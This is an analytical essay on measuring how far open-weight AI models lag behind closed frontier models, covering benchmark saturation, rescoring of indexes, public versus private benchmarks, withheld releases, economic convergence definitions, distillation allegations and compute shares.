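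Then 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a new heat record, and people began to talk about acceleration instead. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, tested for both a slowdown and an acceleration and found statistical evidence for neither. A steady warming trend since the 1970s, plus ordinary year-to-year variation, was enough to explain the slow years and the record years. ClimateChangePost's *No slowdown, no acceleration* cautioned that smaller changes in the trend could still have been hidden in the noise.

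Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, looked again with data up to 2023. They used changepoint models, which search a record for dates when its trend changes and account for the number of dates searched. They found little evidence that the rate of warming had changed since the 1970s. They also calculated the smallest change that anyone could detect. "If there's an acceleration in global warming, we can't statistically detect it yet," Beaulieu said in Lancaster University's *Global warming is happening, but not statistically ‘surging,’ new study finds*.

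Two years later, Foster and Rahmstorf, who had found no acceleration in 2017, published "Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly", which RealClimate (2026) discusses. According to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*, the faster warming began around 2014. If so, it was already under way when the 2017 study found no evidence of it. Two or three years of faster warming were too few to stand out, so the earlier study wasn't wrong, but anyone who took its result as proof of a steady trend would have been misled. But Robert Lund, a statistician who worked on the 2024 study, told Live Science that he was less sure about the acceleration, and it is still unclear how much of the extra warming is natural variation.

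Climate scientists had decades of monthly measurements and still needed years to agree on whether the trend had changed. AI forecasters have at most a few dozen leading releases. But AI lags could change much faster than the climate, so a large trend would show up within a year or two. For small trends, the best forecasters can do is follow the 2024 study and publish the smallest change they could have detected with their data.

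### A gap with thousands of observations

Some AI gaps do have enough data to show a direction. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures how far the models that researchers test trail the frontier. For example, a medical paper from 2026 may report what "AI" can do after testing only GPT-4o. The study covers 18,574 papers, selected from 112,303 candidates, that tested named language models in applied fields such as medicine, law, coding, education and science. For each paper, it compares the ECI score of the best model tested with that of the best model available when the researchers ran their tests.

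The gap grew by 4.07 ECI points a year, with a 95% interval of 3.75 to 4.45. This estimate is based on 12,242 papers from 2,361 journals. Papers in the same journal may resemble each other, so Gringras and Salahshoor calculated the interval by drawing whole journals at random rather than single papers. The interval is narrow and far from zero, so there is no real doubt that the gap widened. It also grew in every field they had chosen in advance.

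The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Most papers don't give the dates of their tests, so the main analysis assumes the tests took place 180 days before publication. On that assumption, the median gap is 10.45 points. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a usable score, it is only 3.52 points. Changing the assumed delay from a year to zero moves the median gap from 3.83 to 14.84 points, but the gap grows over time under every delay tried. A measurement can therefore give a poor estimate of a gap's size and still reliably show its direction, as long as its errors stay roughly the same from year to year.

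Even in this case, someone who looked only at 2024 might have wrongly concluded that researchers were catching up, because the gap narrowed that year before it grew again.

Gringras and Salahshoor's narrow interval describes how fast the gap grew between 2023 and early 2026. It doesn't account for the chance that the frontier will speed up or stall next year. Adding more papers wouldn't fix this, because all 12,242 were compared with the same frontier, which rose through a much smaller number of model releases.

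## Whether the benchmarks create or hide the trend

Collecting more releases reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for benchmarks that bias every measurement in the same direction. If the tests make followers look a little closer to the leader each year than they are, a longer record only makes the wrong estimate more precise. A forecaster who finds a trend therefore still has to check whether it comes from the models or the benchmarks.

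### How a full benchmark shrinks a constant gap

As models improve, their scores on a benchmark climb from near 0% to near 100%, and at both ends the benchmark barely separates them. A constant gap in capability therefore appears as a score gap that widens and then narrows. The table shows this effect for ARC-AGI, using Epoch AI's formula for expected scores with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. The follower stays 8 ECI points behind the leader throughout, which was the average gap in early 2026.

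| Leader's ECI | Follower's ECI | Leader's score | Follower's score | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 127 | 10% | 2% | 8 |
| 145 | 137 | 48% | 15% | 33 |
| 155 | 147 | 88% | 58% | 30 |
| 165 | 157 | 98% | 92% | 6 |

At 14 ECI points a year, each row comes about eight and a half months after the one above it. The follower stays about seven months behind, but on a chart of the raw scores the gap would quadruple and then nearly disappear.

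The cause is the shape of the curve. One more ECI point raises the expected score by

slope × score × (1 − score)

On ARC-AGI, that is 5.3 percentage points for a model scoring 50%, 1.9 for one at 90% and 0.4 for one at 98%.

Comparing odds instead of percentages removes most of this distortion. In every row of the table, the leader's odds of success are 5.4 times the follower's. But odds don't help if the questions are faulty. If the answer key is wrong for 4% of the questions, a perfect model scores 96%, and the strongest models bunch together just below that. Faulty benchmarks seem to be common. Of eight that Epoch AI reviewed in October 2026, it verified one, graded three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

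Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. In its data, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a set of math competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath. A better model could gain at most 22 points on the competition problems, so only FrontierMath had much room left to show progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills most relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure".

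### Why a lag in months is safer than a gap in points

On 1 September 2026, Mozilla put the best open-weight model three points behind on the Intelligence Index and five behind on the ECI. The two gaps can't be compared because each index has its own units. Even within one index, a point may mean different things at different scores. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ in this respect, because the distance between two scores depends on modelling assumptions.

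The lag avoids this problem because it depends only on the order in which models reached each level. Stretching the top of the scale would change every score gap there, but not which closed model first matched a given follower's score.

A full benchmark still makes the lag less certain. Suppose a benchmark has n questions and a model answers a share S of them correctly. The standard error of the score is √(S × (1 − S) / n). Dividing it by the gain in score per ECI point gives the error in ability:

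error in ECI points = 1 / (slope × √(n × S × (1 − S)))

With 100 questions and ARC-AGI's slope, the error is about 1 point for a model that scores 50% and 3.4 points for one that scores 98%. At the frontier's recent pace, those errors equal 25 days and three months of progress. So a lag measured on a benchmark where scores are near 100% may be right on average, but any single measurement is unreliable.

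### How today's tests blur older models

The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale. On ARC-AGI, a model at 120 on the ECI should score 0.5% and a model at 130 should score 3.8%. On 100 questions, that 10-point ECI difference is about three more correct answers.

This affects any index that applies current tests to old models. yaroslavvb used version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index for the whole period since 2023, and the index ranked Solar Mini above Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 2 70B and Qwen-72B, which were stronger open models of the time. yaroslavvb removed Solar Mini by hand, but less obvious mistakes may remain, especially early in the series.

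Artificial Analysis has to keep replacing the tests in its index because models become too capable for them. In early 2025, the index combined seven tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025). Only three of them (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and SciCode) were still among the nine in version 4.1.1. Version 5.0.1 added harder editions of others, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0. The company's Progress Index avoids this problem by using one scale that "stays consistent over time".

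This turnover also makes old predictions hard to check. Dborin's line reached zero on 3 December 2026, but the tests in the index it used have since changed. A new version of a test can also make it look as if AI has progressed. The second version of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI introduced in June 2026, showed a significant increase in AI's math capabilities. A chart that joined scores from the two versions might show a jump that came partly from the new test.

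### When old scores change

The ECI, which links tests together, has a different weakness. Epoch AI's refits change old scores, so the size of a gap can differ between editions.

| Model | October 2025 edition | Mid-2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 139.6 | 142.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 138.3 | 143.4 |

Between the October and mid-2026 editions of Epoch AI's scores, GPT-5's lead over DeepSeek-R1 fell from 10.4 points to 7.8, although neither model had changed. Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150, so the lead shrank because DeepSeek-R1's score rose. The 2.6-point drop equals about two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Claude Opus 4 moved from just below DeepSeek-R1 to just above it. Some of these changes may have occurred because the October edition scored each setting of a model separately, while the mid-2026 edition gave each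 model one score.

By the strict count, DeepSeek-R1's lag at release stayed at 162 days, because o1 was the first closed model to score higher in both editions. Re-estimation cut Kimi K2's lag by about three months, when the model had already been out for most of a year. The model's October score was below that of o1-mini, which OpenAI had released 303 days before Kimi K2. Its revised score was above o1-mini's but still below that of o1, which came out 207 days before Kimi K2.

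Forecasters can avoid false trends of this kind by recalculating the entire history from one edition, or from each edition in turn. A trend that appears with only one edition probably comes from the scoring.

### Public and private benchmarks

Developers can also train on the questions in a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident. Håvard Ihle, who runs WeirdML, looked for signs of this by comparing nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions outsiders can't download. The study, *How far behind are open models?*, measured the lag in three steps:

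1. Set a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points.
2. Find the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each threshold.
3. Count the months between them, and assign the result to the open-weight model's release date.

For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. Many benchmarks lacked results for some important models, so Ihle had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether an untested model would probably have crossed the threshold first. People sometimes overruled it, always to keep a measurement it had rejected. About 110 measurements remained.

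Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 months on the public ones. Ihle concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag was smallest around January 2025 on both kinds of benchmark and has grown since.

Even the public figure isn't quite comparable with a lag at release, because a new open-weight model often crosses several thresholds at once, including some that closed models crossed long before. Kimi K2.5 contributed a lag of about 10 months on ARC-AGI-2, although Ihle acknowledges that the model was closer to the frontier than that.

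The record is least complete for the most recent period. A reader calculated that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 score for DeepSeek V4 Pro would add lags of about five months and of eight to nine months. Ihle agreed that such scores could affect the result but was reluctant to mix in CAISI's figures because the agency runs the models differently.

### What else could explain the factor of two

Training on public questions is a plausible explanation. Epoch AI reports some evidence that open-weight developers optimize for benchmarks more aggressively, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on both of CAISI's private tests. But public and private benchmarks differ in other ways.

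Testers often avoid sending private benchmark questions to Chinese developers, to keep the questions secret. Instead, they run the open-weight models through other hosting companies that promise not to store the data. A hosting company can set up a model slightly wrong, which lowers its scores in ways that testers may not notice. Ihle warns that this could make the gap look larger, especially on private benchmarks.

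Some closed models may have an advantage on the private tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. Whenever someone tests a closed model on ARC-AGI, the questions pass through the developer's services. Developers reported many of the scores on public tests themselves, including every open-weight result that counted on Humanity's Last Exam. The private and public tests also cover different subjects. All three benchmarks in Ihle's "reasoning" category, which had the largest gap, are private.

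The factor of two therefore probably overstates the effect of training on the questions. A fairer comparison would use only the six benchmarks, three public and three private, that Ihle's audit rated as cleanly run by a single tester. Even so, the gap in practical work could be larger than either figure. Ihle suspects that open-weight developers concentrate more on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks, while the large closed developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use their models.

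### A constant bias and a growing one

For someone who wants to know the direction of the gap, the size of the bias matters less than whether it changes. If public benchmarks make the lag look b months too short, then

measured lag = true lag − b

measured trend = true trend − growth in b

A constant bias of four months shifts every measured lag by the same amount, so it doesn't change the trend. If the bias had instead grown from zero to four months between January 2025 and the spring of 2026, it would have lowered the measured trend by about three months a year, and a lag that was really growing at that rate would have looked flat.

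Ihle's two curves are evidence against such a large change. The public and private lags both rose, on two sets of benchmarks with no tests in common. If the public benchmarks alone had become more misleading, the public lag should have stayed level or fallen while the private one rose. Ihle says this suggests the trend is real but doesn't demonstrate it.

The comparison can't reveal a bias that affects both sets. If open-weight developers have become better at benchmark-like tasks in general, both curves would understate how fast the gap has grown. The bias might also be proportional. If public benchmarks always showed half the true lag, a growing lag would still appear to grow, but at half its true speed. Hosting quality could also create a trend, because the private lag would shrink if hosting companies fixed their mistakes, even if the models stayed the same.

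### A new set of tests for each era

Cloutier and colleagues reject measuring the whole history with one set of tests. They argue that every benchmark belongs to an era, because designers build it to tell current models apart, developers raise their scores until it is saturated, and everyone then moves on to another. Their tests for the first era included simple word problems and single-function programs, which would be useless for comparing the agents of 2026.

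In their view, the gap moves in cycles. A leading laboratory discovers something important, trains a model with it and jumps ahead. Other laboratories work out how it was done, copy it and catch up.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes the opposing approach and links all the benchmarks on one scale. The two approaches differ on whether a single number can capture a new kind of skill. Cloutier and colleagues start the era of agents with Claude Opus 4.5, but that model did not advance the frontier on the mid-2026 ECI. It scored 149.89, just below GPT-5, which was more than three months older.

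An index that averages many skills can miss both a jump in one of them and the followers' progress in matching it. Separate tests for each era solve this problem, but the lags from different eras are then measured on different scales. The choice of tests also matters within an era. By Ihle's thresholds, DeepSeek-R1 reached o1-preview's level on several tests in 4.3 months. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, partly by "personal taste and popularity", R1 did not reach that level until its May 2025 version, after 8.5 months.

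The claim that catch-up times halve with each era therefore depends on the choice of tests as well as models. The cycles are more convincing because they explain why the lag might widen for a while without any lasting change.

### One question, two indexes

In June 2026, yaroslavvb's chart using the Intelligence Index showed a much shorter lag in recent months, but another forecaster's chart using ECI scores showed no such steep drop.

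Missing scores explain part of the difference. Epoch AI's late-May table had no score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Epoch had not yet scored GLM-5.2, so the ECI chart lacked two of the models that made the lag look short on the other index. But the indexes also rank the closed models differently. The next table uses yaroslavvb's match for each open-weight model and shows when the closed frontier first reached that level on the ECI.

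| Open-weight model | Match on the Intelligence Index | Lag on the Intelligence Index | First closed model at that level on the ECI | Lag on the ECI if the match holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.2 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 months |

The lag grows by more than a month on the Intelligence Index and shrinks by more than a month on the ECI, even though both calculations assume that the two open-weight models match the same closed models. Most of the disagreement comes from how the indexes rank two closed models. The ECI puts Gemini 3 Pro above Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out three months later, while the Intelligence Index puts it below. The ECI lags are hypothetical, because the open-weight models might not match the same closed models on that index. Still, the apparent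 trend can change solely because of how an index ranks the leading models.

The measured trend also depends on the mix of skills. In Dborin's comparison of 18 benchmarks, the coding lag fell by more than a year while most of the other lags rose moderately, so the average barely changed. If only the coding lag fell, by about 13.5 months, the other 17 must have risen by about 0.8 months on average. An index that gave coding a quarter of the weight would then show the lag falling by nearly three months, assuming lags can be averaged this simply. Both results would be correct for their own mix of tasks, so a forecaster has to decide which mix matters before choosing an index.

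### Cybersecurity and furniture

Looking at one skill at a time avoids having to decide how much weight to give each skill. Epoch AI's two measurements from autumn 2026 gave similar lags in very different fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, and the other measurement gave about seven months in furniture assembly.

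The cyber figure comes from a version of the ECI that adds 34 cyber benchmarks. GLM-5.3 scored 160, above GPT-5.4 from March, while the leading closed models had reached 171 by October. According to Epoch AI, some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

The 11-point difference can't show whether the cyber gap is widening faster than the general one. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that every domain score is scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If cyber skills improved twice as fast as other skills, the scores would not show it. The lag in months is more reliable, since the scaling doesn't change the order of the models.

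The furniture test uses 60 photos from three builds. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If each photo counts as one question, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, or roughly one month of progress at that rate.

Scores on this test will soon approach the maximum. If the odds of success keep growing at the same rate, the leader will score about 95% seven months later, and a follower exactly seven months behind will go from 44% to 80%. The gap would shrink from 36 percentage points to 15 even though the lag stayed the same.

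Neither figure shows that open-weight models are further behind in these fields than in general, where the strict rule also gave a lag of six months for early 2026. Results vary within a field too. AISI found two different lags for GLM-5.2 on different cyber tests. Epoch AI measured the cyber and furniture lags only once each, so these results can't show whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Epoch AI would have to repeat the same measurements with later models to find out.

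### Models the public can't use

All these lags start from models that the public, or at least outside testers, can use, but laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka points out. The effect on the lag is easy to calculate:

public lag = true lag + follower's delay − leader's delay

Suppose the leader finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 March. A follower finishes an equally good model on 1 June and releases it on 15 June. The true lag is five months, but the lag between releases is three and a half.

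Both sides delayed public releases in 2026. Google DeepMind gave partners Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released it to the public 13 days later. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would delay the public release by about two weeks for security checks, according to KrASIA. These two delays would almost cancel out in the formula.

Other models are missing from the general index. According to Epoch AI, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a score on the cyber index but none on the general ECI, so it counts towards the frontier in the cyber comparison but not in the general one. The table behind the four-month estimate in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) also lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as "unreleased", with no score.

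A constant delay shortens every lag by the same amount, so it doesn't change the trend. A false trend appears when the leaders' delay changes relative to the followers'. If security concerns make restricted releases more common, the public lag could shrink even if the followers aren't catching up.

The error also affects the two measures at different times. The score gap looks too small as soon as the leader withholds a better model, and it jumps when the model comes out. The lag is unaffected until a follower reaches the withheld model's level, which may take several months. A forecaster who sees the score gap narrow while the leaders release nothing new therefore can't tell whether the followers are catching up or the leaders are withholding better models. Measuring the lag from the first day that partners could use a model, where companies publish that date, removes part of the error.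 For Gemini 4 Argon, this would add 13 days to the lag of any follower that matches it, but nobody outside Google DeepMind knows how long the model had existed before partners could use it.

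## What a stable lag implies about catching up

If the lag stays at four months, followers reach each capability level four months after the leaders, who have moved on by then. This could continue for years without the followers getting any closer to the frontier, even if the lag were measured without error, on perfect tests and with no hidden models. How many points behind they are depends on how fast the leaders are improving.

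### When the frontier speeds up

Suppose the frontier rises by 1 point a month and the follower is four months behind. Since L = G/s, the score gap is 4 points. Now suppose the frontier speeds up to 2 points a month. If the lag stays at four months, the score gap doubles to 8 points. If the score gap stays at 4 points, the lag halves to two months.

Neither change happens overnight. With a constant lag, the follower spends the next four months repeating the leader's slow period while the leader is already moving at the new speed. If the frontier speeds up from s₁ to s₂ points a month, the score gap t months later is

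G(t) = s₁ × L + (s₂ − s₁) × t

until t reaches L. Then the follower speeds up too, and the gap settles at s₂ × L. With a constant score gap, the follower has to speed up on the same day as the leader.

| Months after the speed-up | Score gap if the lag stays at 4 months | Lag if the score gap stays at 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 points | 4 months |
| 1 | 5 points | 3 months |
| 2 | 6 points | 2 months |
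| 3 | 7 points | 2 months |
| 4 | 8 points | 2 months |
| 5 | 8 points | 2 months |

For four months, a chart of scores would show the gap widening, although the follower is still exactly as many months behind as before. The gap should stop widening after a period about as long as the lag. If it widens for much longer than that, the lag itself is growing.

### The frontier since spring 2026

The frontier seems to have sped up recently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led the ECI with 159.35 in April 2026, and Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November.

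Epoch AI re-estimated the whole scale between those dates, when it switched to a Bayesian model. The two AI models it uses to fix the scale kept their scores, although Epoch AI warns in its FAQ that it may revisit them. The scores of models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about 1 point on average, which is small compared with a rise of almost 15 points.

That rise took 200 days, so the frontier gained about 2.2 points a month, or between 2.1 and 2.4 if the new method moved one of the two scores by a point. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro, it had gained 1.1 points a month, so the pace doubled, as in the example. A six-month lag amounted to less than 7 points at the old pace and amounts to more than 13 at the new one. An 8-point gap used to mean a lag of more than seven months and now means less than four, so if the gap is still 8 points, the lag has halved.

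The doubling depends heavily on one model, Fable 5.2. On 23 October the record was 169, a rise of only 1.6 points a month since April. Epoch AI notes that Fable 5.2 is above the earlier trend but is "just one data point".

The scale may also exaggerate an acceleration. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that the 2024 speed-up in both the ECI and METR's time horizons may be a shared measurement artefact, because the benchmarks people use depend partly on the models available at the time. If the same thing happened in 2026, it would distort the score gap but not the lag.

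### What economists mean by convergence

Economists have argued for decades about whether poor countries are catching up with rich ones, and part of the argument was about what "catching up" means. Bernard and Durlauf (1994), in *Interpreting Tests of the Convergence Hypothesis*, set out two definitions. Under the weaker one, two countries converge over a fixed period if the best forecast of the income gap at the end is smaller than the gap at the start. For AI scores, with G(t) as the score gap today and T as the length of the period, this means

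forecast of G(t + T) < G(t)

Under the stronger definition, the long-run forecasts for the two countries have to be equal, so the forecast gap must approach zero as the horizon k grows:

forecast of G(t + k) → 0 as k → ∞

A steady lag is inconsistent with the weaker definition of catching up, a shrinking score gap, unless the leaders slow down. If the frontier rises at a constant rate, the gap stays the same, and if the frontier speeds up, the gap grows.

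A steady four-month lag also contradicts the stronger definition if it lasts forever and the frontier never stops rising, because the long-run forecasts would then never be equal. But a few months of data can't show that it will last forever. *The slow convergence of per capita income between the developing countries* (Dufrénot, Mignon and Naccache, 2009) mentions 2% a year as the usual rate of convergence in growth studies. An 8-point gap closing at that rate would still be 7.84 points after a year and would take about 35 years to fall to 4. The long-run forecasts would be equal, but no test on a year of releases could distinguish this gap from one that never closes.

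A gap that shrinks along a straight line meets the weaker definition, but Silva Lopes (2024) points out in *Assessing Income Convergence with a Long-Run Forecasting Approach* that if the line continues, the laggard overtakes the leader and a gap opens in the other direction. Mozilla's trends in time horizons had open-weight models catching up in a little under 11 months. If those trends continued for another 11 months, closed models would be as far behind as the open-weight models were at the start. Few people who extrapolate a closing gap seem to expect this reversal.

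Silva Lopes also describes how a forecast based on a good decade can fail. For 10 to 12 years at the start of this century, many poor countries, led by China and India, were catching up with rich ones at unprecedented speed, but the process then lost momentum.

Silva Lopes asks how fast a gap would have to close to disappear by a given date, and whether past variation makes that speed plausible. Italy, for example, would have to close its income gap with the United States by 0.58% a year to eliminate it in 82 years. Silva Lopes rules out convergence only if the data make it very unlikely.

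For open-weight models, a six-month lag would have to shrink by six months a year to disappear in one year, or by three months a year to disappear in two. The five ECI releases from May 2025 to April 2026 gave a trend, with 90% confidence, between the lag shrinking by four months a year and growing by almost seven. If that trend continued, open-weight models would be very unlikely to catch up within a year, but they could still catch up within two. The lag could also more than double in the first year.

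Longer records don't always show whether a gap is closing. In *A novel test of economic convergence in time series*, Hualde and Olmo compared tests on the output of the G7 countries from 1990 to 2022. The standard tests suggested that the countries were not converging, while the new test was more favorable to convergence. Hualde and Olmo attribute the difference to the standard tests' low statistical power in small samples. In their simulations, the new test had its largest advantage with 25 to 50 observations, more than any series of leading open-weight releases contains.

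Their definition is also broader. Two economies converge if one moves in a fixed positive proportion to the other, apart from temporary deviations. By that standard, a follower that always improved at 80% of the leader's pace would be converging even though the gap between their scores grew every month. Readers who see a claim that two series "converge" therefore need to know which definition the analyst used.

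A condition that Silva Lopes takes from the economist Pesaran may best describe a steady lag. It requires only that, at every future date, the gap has at least a given probability of being below some fixed size. Pesaran acknowledged that this amounts to "non-divergence". If the lag stays at L months and the frontier never rises faster than s points a month for long, the score gap can't grow beyond s × L, but the followers don't catch up.

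### Choosing the followers afterwards

A steady lag for a group doesn't mean that any particular member is keeping pace. *On the Role of Economic History in the Convergence Debate* (Brandi, 2000) recounts a well-known error of this kind. In 1986 the economist William Baumol found that rich countries had converged since 1870, but his sample contained only countries that were rich in 1979, so it left out those that had started rich and fallen behind. When Bradford DeLong instead chose the countries that were rich in 1870, the convergence disappeared.

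The lag of open-weight models involves a similar selection, because forecasters always compare the frontier with whichever follower is best at the time. Meta had the best open-weight model in July 2024, followed by DeepSeek, Alibaba, DeepSeek again and Moonshot. This is the right comparison for a defender, who cares about the best model anyone can download. But an investor couldn't have relied on the steady lag to predict how far behind Meta would be in 2026, because it doesn't track any single company.

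Brandi also explains that tests based on the history of a gap assume the economies have settled into a stable pattern. If the economies are still in transition, the tests can wrongly show no convergence. The leading AI developer changed at least four times in about a year and a half, so the field has probably not settled and these long-run tests may be unreliable for it.

### Two mechanisms behind the same flat line

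Brandi cites a comparison between economic growth and a foot race. Being behind can help a country grow faster, because it can adopt what the leaders have already worked out, but it doesn't help a runner go faster. AI developers may be in either situation, and both can produce a constant lag.

In the first mechanism, the follower copies. It collects the leader's outputs or learns its methods, trains a model and releases it, and the lag is the time these steps take. Copying may also be gradual, with the follower closing a fraction k of the score gap every month. The gap then settles at the size where the follower gains as much each month as the leader does:

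k × G = s, so G = s/k and L = G/s = 1/k

If k is a quarter, the lag is four months, whatever the frontier's pace.

In the second mechanism, each side grows on its own inputs. Suppose a model's score rises by a fixed number of points with every doubling of effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. If the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and both sides' effective compute doubles every D months, the follower needs log₂(R) doublings to reach the leader's present level:

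L = D × log₂(R)

If the leader has eight times as much effective compute as the follower, and effective compute doubles every two months, the follower is six months behind. The lag stays at six months as long as the ratio and the doubling time don't change.

Although the two lines look the same, the mechanisms predict different responses to a change.

| Change | If the follower copies | If both grow on their own inputs |
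|---|---|---|
| The leader pauses | The follower catches up and stops | The follower catches up and then overtakes |
| The follower loses access to what it copies | The lag grows by up to a month every month | The lag stays the same |
| The follower's compute doubles | The lag falls slightly, because training takes less time | The lag falls once, by D months |
| The leader's pace doubles, with no change in the follower's inputs | The lag stays the same and the score gap doubles | The lag stays the same until the follower reaches the level at which the leader sped up, then grows by half a month every month |

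If the leader pauses, the score gap closes whether the follower copies the leader or progresses independently, so the closing alone would not show which is happening. A follower that copies with a fixed four-month delay would draw level after four months. One that copies gradually would still have 37% of the gap left after four months and 14% after eight. An independent follower with a four-month lag would also draw level after four months. Forecasters would have to wait and see whether it went on to pass the leader's score to tell it from the fixed-delay copier.

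In the example with a six-month lag, doubling the follower's compute halves R from 8 to 4 but shortens the lag only from six months to four. If the leader also doubles its compute, R stays at 8 and the lag stays at six months.

Real developers make progress both by copying the leader and through their own work. A follower that gets half of its monthly progress from copying would slow down without access to the leader's models, but it would not stop.

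### What is known about distillation

The evidence on the scale of distillation consists mostly of accusations. Michael Horowitz of CFR reports that Anthropic and OpenAI alleged that more than 24,000 fake accounts carried out over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. Horowitz attributes this activity to DeepSeek, but the total may include other Chinese developers, so it can't reliably show how much distillation contributed to any one model. In April 2026, a day before DeepSeek released V4, the White House also accused Chinese actors of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale.

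Sixteen million exchanges can be valuable for training an AI model, even though they are a small amount of text by the standards of the field. Assuming 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, while a large model's initial training may use more than ten trillion. But developers can use the leader's outputs late in training, when a relatively small number of good worked solutions can teach a model how to reason or use tools.

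Chris McGuire, another CFR fellow, believes that distillation saves DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research costs. But nobody has published a convincing estimate of how many months of lag distillation removes.

There is also evidence of independent engineering. McGuire says a new design lets V4 process a million tokens at once with a fraction of the computation DeepSeek's V3 would need, and takes this as a sign that Chinese laboratories are largely keeping pace with American ones in efficiency.

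### What the compute shares imply

The difference in computing power is better documented. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

If capability depended only on the number of chips, these figures would imply a far longer lag than anyone has measured. With R at 7.2 and D at nine months, the formula gives a lag of nearly 26 months, but Epoch AI's average for Chinese models was seven. For the formula to give seven months, effective compute would have to double every two and a half months, or grow almost 30-fold a year. Chips account for a factor of 2.5, so both the leader and the follower would have to improve efficiency about 12-fold a year. A follower with a seventh of the chips for its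 experiments would struggle to do that unless it learned about many of the improvements from others.

The calculation is rough because the shares show where the chips went rather than who uses them. Several American developers split the American capacity and use much of it to serve customers, and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. Still, R would have to be below 2 for chips alone to produce a seven-month lag.

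Estimates for individual models also suggest that compute is only part of the explanation. This table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how many calculations went into training each model.

| Model | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
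| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 scored less than 2 points below GPT-5 with about 1/11 of its training compute, and slightly above Grok 4 with about 1/86 of its training compute. Epoch AI labels the compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but even if they were off by a lot, Kimi K2.5 would still have used far less compute than either.

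Between DeepSeek-R1's May version and Kimi K2.5, the training compute of the best open-weight model rose by 45%, or about half a doubling, while its score rose by 6 points. Most of that progress must have come from sources other than larger training runs, such as better methods, better data or the outputs of stronger models. The estimates can't show how much came from each. They also leave out the compute that developers spend on experiments, where a chip shortage may hurt followers more.

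A shortage of chips can also limit how many people use a follower's model through the developer's own service, even when it doesn't lengthen the lag on a benchmark. DeepSeek admitted that it could not offer V4 Pro to most customers because it lacked the chips to run it.

### How followers responded when the frontier sped up

The last row of the table of predictions offers the best available test, because the frontier has already changed speed. It has risen by 14 ECI points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning improved by only 6. If the followers had stayed at 6 points a year, their lag would soon have been growing by almost 0.6 months every month, adding about a year within two years. But the leading open-weight models have mostly arrived two to eight months behind the frontier since the middle of 2024, so the followers must have sped up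 too, soon after the leaders.

Faster growth in chips doesn't explain this, because annual growth in new computing capacity fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The obvious explanation is that the followers adopted reasoning, which supports the copying mechanism if copying is defined broadly. But they could have learned the method from published research as well as from the leaders' outputs, and blocking fake accounts would only stop them from copying the outputs.

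The apparent acceleration of 2026 is much weaker evidence in the same direction. Suppose the leaders' pace doubled in late April and the followers' did not. Followers four months behind would have spent the first four months repeating the leaders' slower period, so their lag would have grown by only a little over a month by early November. By Raschka's count, the lag fell by a month between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ordinary scatter between releases could explain a difference that small. The comparison also uses a different index, and some of the acceleration may not be real.

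The slow period before reasoning models is a partial test of what happens when a leader pauses. The frontier rose only 4 points between March 2023 and June 2024, and Llama 3.1 405B matched it in July 2024. If open-weight models were improving independently of the frontier, they should then have pulled ahead. They did not, but they had only about two months before OpenAI's o1-mini raised the frontier again, which is too short to rule out independent growth.

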